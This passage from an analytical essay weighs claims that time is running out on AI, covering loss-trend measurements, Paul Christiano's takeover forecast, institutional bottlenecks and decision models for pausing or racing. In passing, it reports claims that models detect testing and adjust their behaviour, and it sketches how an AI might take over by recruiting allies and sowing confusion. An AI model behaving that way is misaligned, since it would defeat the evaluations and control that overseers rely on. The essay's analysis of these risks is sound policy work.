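The other new measurement comes from OpenAI. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers score these predictions with a number called loss, which falls as the predictions improve. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

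*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text shrank by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

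This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful, or dangerous, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write programs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. As a possible explanation, METR suggested on 5 December that models might differ in how well they use long answers, but it called this a hypothesis.

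The break may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, the commenter says, it benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once and could quickly use computing power it couldn't use before. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten. The commenter doesn't claim to have proved this but thinks METR should have discussed it.

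Together, the METR and OpenAI findings are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. At Anthropic a capability index began rising faster, while at OpenAI the loss began falling faster without a matching change in the indices. Both findings are consistent with AI accelerating research, but each could also plausibly be explained by the company solving a one-time problem.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as unable to stop them as an ordinary citizen is to stop the American military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development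 continued as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

He gave shorter-term figures a week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. He put the risk of a takeover in that year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence built in that year without such precautions would take over.

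His warning combines a forecast about capability with a judgment about control. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, to support the forecast, he pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

Less evidence supports the judgment about control. Christiano thinks developers can fix many faults in the next few generations of models by grading the models' work better. But he doesn't believe any single current method has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. He hopes AI will find a solution while improving itself. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said models can tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. That makes a good test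 result less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the models would try to seize power.

Christiano's argument about the deadline is unusually specific. He fears that developers who got into trouble could not slow down, because a rival could steal their models or methods and carry on. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained access to internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks would take at least months, and possibly six to 12 months.

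Governments might also find it hard to step in late. A capable AI could recruit human allies and spread confusion, so ordinary people couldn't tell whether AI, a company or their own government was to blame for what was happening.

Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view on pausing. His experience is a good reason to listen to him, but the 10% figure is his own estimate, and there is no record of past takeovers to check it against. The evidence for weak security is much stronger than the evidence for what a superintelligence would do.

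### Could institutions slow it down?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may transform society. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will. The day after Christiano's first lecture, they announced a research group to study such bottlenecks.

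*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in areas where mistakes can kill, people take up new technology decades after its invention. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on tasks that are hard to check. AI has improved very fast at work a computer can check, such as writing valid proofs or programs that run. It is much harder to check whether a research question was worth asking. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR's estimate, which is about well-specified tasks, and mathematical proofs, which are easy to check, both fit this view. But reviewers could judge only the agents of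 mid-2026, and the next generation may do better.

Kapoor and colleagues are most persuasive about effects that depend on hospitals, courts and ordinary businesses. But an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day the model is ready, and criminals don't wait for regulators' approval. Slow institutions may therefore delay many of AI's benefits without delaying some of its dangers. Kapoor and colleagues take the dangers seriously, and call society's ability to withstand them the most neglected defence.

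### The comparison with fusion

Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, has long supported fusion energy and is tired of hearing that it is nearly ready. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) says superintelligence is promised in the same way, with utopia always "one round of investment away". He thinks the promises about superintelligence are worse in one respect, because physicists know how to measure success in fusion but nobody has agreed on how to measure superintelligence.

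Part of his essay was soon out of date, though his complaint about measurement still holds. He called language models "bad at math" in December 2025, but Todd notes that by the following October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. AI has also reached many of its milestones years early, whereas fusion is known for missing them.

Donovan is also right that a false deadline can do damage. If superintelligence fails to arrive, governments and investors will already have moved money from clean energy and education to AI, and will have weakened institutions that might have handled other problems. This objection applies mainly to people who cite the date as a reason to build faster. It applies less to Christiano's proposed security work, which would be useful even if superintelligence were 20 years away.

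### What would change their minds?

Kapoor and colleagues have a test of whether AI agents can choose their own research questions and write papers that expert reviewers accept, and they plan to repeat it with better models. If agents passed, one of the group's main reasons for doubting rapid self-improvement would be gone. Disproving their claim about institutions would take separate evidence, such as hospitals and large companies reorganising themselves within months. A single impressive model wouldn't be enough. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), two of them told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to agree with them. Excitement about its successors is also a poor reason to disagree.

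Christiano should become less worried if METR returned to Anthropic and found that progress had levelled off even though AI was doing more of the research. He should also lower his estimate if researchers found a way to control models that worked when the models detected that they were being tested, or if the companies made their secrets hard to steal. For Donovan, the most telling evidence would be steady AI progress on a measure of superintelligence agreed in advance.

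Waiting to see whether superintelligence arrives is a poor way to find out whose forecast is right. Suppose a reader equally trusts Christiano, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, and a sceptic who puts it at 2%. If the year passes without superintelligence, the reader should still place about 40% of their trust in Christiano and 60% in the sceptic, because Christiano also thought it would probably not happen. If superintelligence does arrive, the reader will know who was right, but perhaps too late to act on it.

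### Which date is well supported?

The evidence that AI will soon gain a capability is good when the task has a clear answer. AI has beaten most forecasts in mathematics and programming. That record and METR's measurements both support the expectation that it will soon do most well-specified research tasks. A date for superintelligence is much less certain, because it depends on open-ended work that AI still did badly in 2026 and on whether the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research keeps getting stronger.

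Predictions of when AI will become dangerous have some support, but how much depends on the danger. The attack on Hugging Face showed that today's agents can do harm nobody asked for, while METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low. We can't tell from how quickly test scores are rising when such harm will become catastrophic, because that also depends on safeguards and on what the models are trying to do.

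The deadline is the least certain of the three, since it combines uncertainty about the danger with uncertainty about how long people need to respond. Christiano estimates that securing the companies would take six to 12 months. If a dangerous system could arrive in November 2027, they would have to start between November 2026 and May 2027, but if it arrived in 2032, they could start in 2031. Nothing METR or OpenAI has measured rules out either date. A treaty would take longer than securing the companies, so its deadline is earlier. Someone who says time is running out therefore has to specify which response they mean.

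## When is a closing-window claim warranted?

Even when a deadline is well supported, people must still decide whether to act before it or think for longer. The answer depends on how much they could learn by waiting and which mistakes they could undo. Economists worked out how to weigh these two factors in the 1970s, in papers about wilderness and roads.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop natural areas when nobody knows how much people will value them later. Builders can still develop an untouched valley if people turn out to care little about it, but nobody can restore a developed one if people turn out to treasure it. Waiting therefore has its own value, called option value.

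Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Suppose a road is worth 110, and the forest in its way is equally likely to turn out to be worth nothing or 200. The forest is worth 100 on average, so building the road now gains an average of 10. If the planners wait until they know the forest's value, half the time they build and gain 110, and half the time they keep the forest and gain nothing. That averages 55, so waiting is worth 45 more than building now, minus whatever drivers lose in the meantime.

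The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for this kind of option value. The outcome must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and there must be a chance to learn more before making it. If nobody learns anything, waiting only postpones the same uncertain decision. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) concluded that investors should go ahead only when the cost of putting off a project exceeds the expected value of what they would learn by waiting.

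Economists proved the option-value argument for waiting in the case of all-or-nothing choices, but it can fail when the choice is how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but not if people strongly dislike having their benefits vary over time. Pacing AI development is a matter of degree, so option value supports it less automatically than it supports delaying the launch of a superintelligence.

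### A simple model

Suppose an action gains B with probability q and otherwise loses L. Deliberation would reveal which outcome would occur, but the window for acting closes in the meantime with probability p.

Suppose an action has probability q of being good. It gains B if it is good and loses L if it is not, and the window for taking it has probability p of closing during deliberation. Acting now is worth qB − (1 − q)L on average. Deliberating first is worth (1 − p)qB on average, because people then act only if the action is good and the window is still open, and otherwise gain and lose nothing. Deliberating is better when p is below (1 − q)L/(qB).

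If B and L are both 100 and q is 0.6, acting now is worth 20, while deliberating with a 50% chance of losing the window is worth 30. Deliberating is better as long as that chance is below two thirds. If q is 0.95, the threshold falls to about 5%. The table gives this threshold when the gain from a good action is 100.

| Chance that the action is good | Loss of 100 if it is bad | Loss of 500 if it is bad |
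|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | Always deliberate |
| 80% | 25% | Always deliberate |
| 95% | 5% | 26% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% |

In the cases marked "always deliberate" in the table, acting now does more harm than good on average, so missing the window would be better than rushing. A high p alone therefore can't justify haste. Someone who proves that a window is about to close still has to show that the action is probably right and that a mistake would not do too much harm.

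Some disagreements about whether to act now come from differences in q, the confidence placed in the proposed remedy, rather than in the deadline. Marc Andreessen and MIRI's leaders both want immediate action, and each side is very sure of its own remedy. Someone who doubts both remedies can accept either side's deadline and still want to deliberate.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Deliberation can give the wrong answer. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. If q is 0.6 and B and L are both 100, deliberating is worth 40 × (1 − p), and the threshold falls from 67% to 50%. If deliberation is right only 60% of the time, it is worth no more than acting at once, even if the window is certain to stay open.

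Imperfect evidence can still help. In one of his models of when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom imagines a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. Such tests can usually identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still improve the expected outcome, because developers can launch early after several passes and hold back after failures, neither of which a fixed delay allows. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

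People may also die during a delay. Amodei writes that he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Suppose that deaths during the deliberation reduce the gain from 100 to 90. With q at 0.6, the threshold falls only from 67% to 63%. With q at 0.95, deliberating is worth at most 85.5 and acting now is worth 90, so the deaths alone are a reason to act at once. Deaths during a delay are therefore a much stronger reason to act when the action is almost certainly safe than when it is a gamble.

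The simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, which counts only people alive today, gives a rough idea of how long it could be worth waiting, given that people would die in the meantime. Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under his formula is about eight months. If it removes 50% a year, the best wait is about 2.6 years, and if it removes 90%, about 1.3 years. The wait is longest at the middle rate because slow research reduces the risk too little to justify a long delay, while fast research removes most of the risk early.

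The chance of losing the window, p, may also depend on the person who cites it. Suppose q is 0.8, so that acting now is worth 60. If developers are racing and p is 0.4, deliberating is worth 48. If an agreement between them would reduce p to 0.1, deliberating would be worth 72. A developer that treats p as fixed will conclude that it should hurry, but it would do better to reach the agreement, provided that doing so sacrifices less than 12 in value.

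### Deliberating while development continues

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, no one builds in the valley while people decide. But governments usually deliberate about AI while companies keep training stronger models, so some of the options they are considering may be gone before they decide.

Suppose each month of development at full speed carries a 3% chance of passing the point after which people can no longer stop. Over a 12-month debate, the chance of losing that option would be about 31%. If a slower pace reduced the monthly chance to 1%, the 12-month chance would be about 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government that wants time to think has to consider how development will proceed in the meantime.

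*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when businesses should adopt AI, cites earlier research on when delaying a decision preserves an option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses, and a meaningful choice when the time comes. A legislature that debates superintelligence while companies build it may have none of these.

The law scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. Companies would report on their models to the government, the law would protect whistleblowers, and agencies would hire and train experts. Winter and Bullock say this preparation takes years, so waiting until the dangers were unmistakable would be too late.

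They reject leaving AI to the market, pointing out that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. They also reject a ban on frontier development, which they consider bad policy with no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Their plan should appeal to people who disagree about nearly everything else, since it costs companies little and would improve almost any later decision.

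But their plan preserves the option to regulate AI, which is different from the option to leave superintelligence unbuilt. Development would continue at close to full speed. Their April 2026 essay also predates METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If preparation takes years, faster progress makes it less likely to finish in time, so anyone convinced by their argument for preparation has a reason to support some slowing too.

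### Six tests

These results suggest six questions for anyone who says a window is closing.

1. Is the threshold or date stated in advance?
2. Is the loss irreversible?
3. Would the proposed action work?
4. Could a faster but still accountable process finish in time?
5. Does the person making the claim control the deadline or profit from it?
6. Does the measure expire?

Horton's test for solar geoengineering also covers risk, urgency and necessity, but not who controls the deadline or when the measure ends.

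Some flaws in a closing-window claim matter more than others. If the proposed action wouldn't work, the deadline is irrelevant. If the person making the claim profits from it, the claim may still be true, but someone else should check it. If the claim lacks a stated threshold or an expiry date, these can sometimes be added.

American federal courts have a procedure for urgent claims. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. To get one before the other side has been heard, the applicant must show that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The applicant usually has to put up money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrong. An order issued without hearing the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to more time.

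Governments could handle urgent claims about AI in a similar way. A developer that wanted to shorten a safety review could accept liability for any harm the full review would have prevented. Officials who withdrew a model in an emergency could have to defend the decision before a judge within 14 days. Under that rule, the officials who ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June would have had to defend the order while it was still in force.

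A fast process also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if CAISI could keep up with every release. Such a deadline speeds up the process by letting developers skip the check, whereas Karen Kornbluh's plan would keep a model off the market until the evidence was ready.

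### Racing a rival

People who want America to beat China to superintelligence seldom say how large a lead would be enough. They could, for example, propose shortening safety reviews only if the best Chinese model came within 30 days of the best American one on an agreed test. Without a threshold, any Chinese advance becomes a reason to hurry, however large the American lead. They also haven't shown that losing a lead of a few months would be irreversible.

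Building faster may not keep America ahead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) points out that American companies can't yet keep determined foreign governments out of their computers. If America raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while quickly improving security could leave America with a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most.

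The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. If so, there is time for a 30-day safety review of a new model, and America could speed up again if China came close. However, the delays from repeated reviews would add up, and these estimates are the judgment of a group that wants AI to slow down. Raschka's figure of 93 days for released models leaves less time for reviews.

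The companies that cite the AI race profit from speed and help set the pace. Politicians who cite it may do neither, so self-interest is a weaker reason to doubt their claims. But like the companies, they rarely propose a date or event after which normal procedures would return.

A closing-window claim justifies some quick measures, such as repairing software and protecting AI companies from spies. In the model, q is high and L is small for these measures, so even a modest chance of losing the window justifies acting now. Skipping safety checks on a frontier model is different because the possible loss includes a catastrophe.

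### Keeping careful developers in front

A careful company that falls behind doesn't necessarily lose its influence for good. OpenAI overtook Google, and by November 2026 Anthropic ranked ahead of OpenAI on one leading index. Catching up could become much harder if the leader's AI took over the leader's research, so the claim that lost influence can't be regained also depends on recursive self-improvement. A company that makes this claim should state in advance what evidence would show that the loss had become permanent.

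Whether staying in front would help depends on how the company uses its lead. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Such a pause therefore meets the test of expiry better than most government measures. But he wrote in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. A company that is nearly level with its rival has almost no time to slow down for caution before the rival catches up.

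The claim is weakest on self-interest, because a company that says it must stay in front helps create the deadline, profits from meeting it and judges whether it is being careful enough. According to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026), decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one lab, company or special interest group. By that standard, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should be able to cite its own good intentions to avoid an outside check.

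A careful company can compete and set a good example without a closing-window claim. It needs the claim only to excuse a risk that others would normally forbid, and the claim is weak for that purpose. The company could strengthen it by promising to use a stated share of its lead for safety work and having outsiders check that it did.

### Slowing or stopping

Campaigners for a slowdown or ban make the strongest case for irreversibility, since extinction is permanent and people might never regain control from a superintelligence. Their thresholds are less satisfactory. MIRI, for example, wants a halt before anyone builds superintelligence, but nobody can observe exactly how close that point is.

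The AI Futures Project proposes more definite thresholds. It wants aggressive pacing to begin roughly when AI companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Members of the group give median dates for this between 2027 and 2030. The group would also like governments eventually to limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example to 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. It admits that this limit is enormously high, noting that American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

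A slowdown must also let people learn something or protect them while it lasts. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than a year. Gan's scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating all coding to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it.

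In this scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. That fits into the 30 months available, the original 18 plus the year of delay. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

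Gan also describes a plan that would work if research were at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year only on safety research and then develops AI at the original speed. Because its computing power has grown during that year, it needs a smaller share for development and can put the rest into safety. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value AI would have given them over five years. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

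Slowing down can increase the danger. A company that delays its next model still runs the current one, which could cause a catastrophe during the delay. In Gan's scenario, limiting development to 7.7% of a company's computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. Even with the usual amount of safety research, after about month 16 at full speed, another month of waiting adds more risk than it removes, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

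All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and doing so would help to settle whether slowing down would work. Until then, campaigners who say time would save us are guessing about research, just as people who want to race are guessing about dominance. The campaigners' guess has more in its favour, because current models misbehave in ways that can be studied, but that doesn't show how many months researchers would need.

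A slowdown must also be practical. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) treats practicality as the hardest part, especially between countries. Its author is somewhat more hopeful about domestic rules, and thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause now with almost no preparation, by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A later rule could reserve 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow progress only a little if AI improved slowly, since a nine-month-old model would still be nearly as good as the newest one. It would slow progress much more if AI improved rapidly, so people on both sides of the disagreement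 about recursive self-improvement might accept it. But in Gan's scenario, a longer delay of 21 months would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because it would extend the period when the models were most dangerous.

Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be good today, but they all want to try a moderate version immediately. For instance, companies could devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research. A trial would let officials learn how to enforce the rules without committing to a long slowdown. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes the same point about businesses, which learn things from a small trial that they can't learn by waiting.

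On international agreements, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the existing talks with China to develop shared guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. The talks and the trials can go through ordinary procedures, and the evidence justifies starting them now. A temporary domestic slowdown is also reasonable if outsiders can check it and developers use the time to work on safety. An indefinite worldwide ban would protect against the worst loss, but it is harder to justify because it needs the cooperation of rival governments and may have no clear end.

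Company leaders who call for pacing should face the same outside checks as those who call for speed, because they influence the deadline and may profit from the rules. Campaigners who don't work for AI companies can't control the deadline and usually have little money at stake.

### If a pause is hard to lift

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a pause is needed. Pausing gains 100 if it is needed and loses 10 if it isn't, a small loss because people can soon end an unnecessary pause. Pausing now is then worth 23. If deliberating first would show whether the pause is needed, it is worth 30 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the window closes in the meantime. Pausing now is therefore better if p is above about 23%. But if an unnecessary pause might become permanent and would lose 100, pausing now is worth −40, and no deadline could justify it. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore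 explain how it would end as carefully as why it is urgent.

Winter and Bullock warn that regulations are hard to change once in place. They suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because countries burned other fuels instead. This adds weight to Bostrom's fear that a worldwide ban could become permanent.

Some restrictions on technology last for decades, while others are short. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and the ban remained in place for more than fifty years. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and in the same proposal called for an international conference to decide what to do next. The conference met at Asilomar in California the following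 February, and the scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules.

An AI pause could likewise have a fixed term, with a date for reviewing the evidence. But ending it automatically might be dangerous if researchers had made little progress and companies had accumulated chips. The law would have to state what happens if legislators fail to agree at the end of the term, and whichever side preferred that outcome would only have to block a vote. A reasonable compromise would be to let broad limits on AI lapse unless legislators renew them, and to keep a narrow ban on superintelligence until they vote to lift it. Delaying superintelligence unnecessarily would be harmful, but legislators could still end the delay.

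### If people miss the threshold

A threshold stated in advance can be wrong or go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but Winter and Bullock point out that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. The final training run for the base model of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, apparently cost less than $6 million.

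Even a simple phrase can take years to define. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report critical cyber incidents, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later.

The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about its own threshold, the full automation of coding. By the time everyone agreed that AI had reached it, AI might already have passed more dangerous milestones. The group finds it just as hard to define an irreversible AI takeover. A billion deaths would be an unmistakable sign, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. It would be an earlier sign if a chief executive could no longer switch off the company's data centre, though people might disagree about whether that had happened.

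Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definitions because it can act faster than a legislature. They accept that this gives unelected officials more power and want Congress and the White House to supervise those officials. Several triggers would also be safer than one. For example, a slowdown could begin when AI reached a certain test score, did a certain share of a company's research, or had a serious escape, whichever came first. The law could also require a public review on a fixed date, in case all the triggers failed.

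Triggers early enough to leave time for a response will sometimes be false alarms, and Bostrom warns that people who think a pause was pointless may refuse to support one later when it is needed. This is a good reason to start with a small response, such as a 30-day halt to new training runs while outsiders examine the evidence. If the alarm is false, the companies can resume work within weeks.
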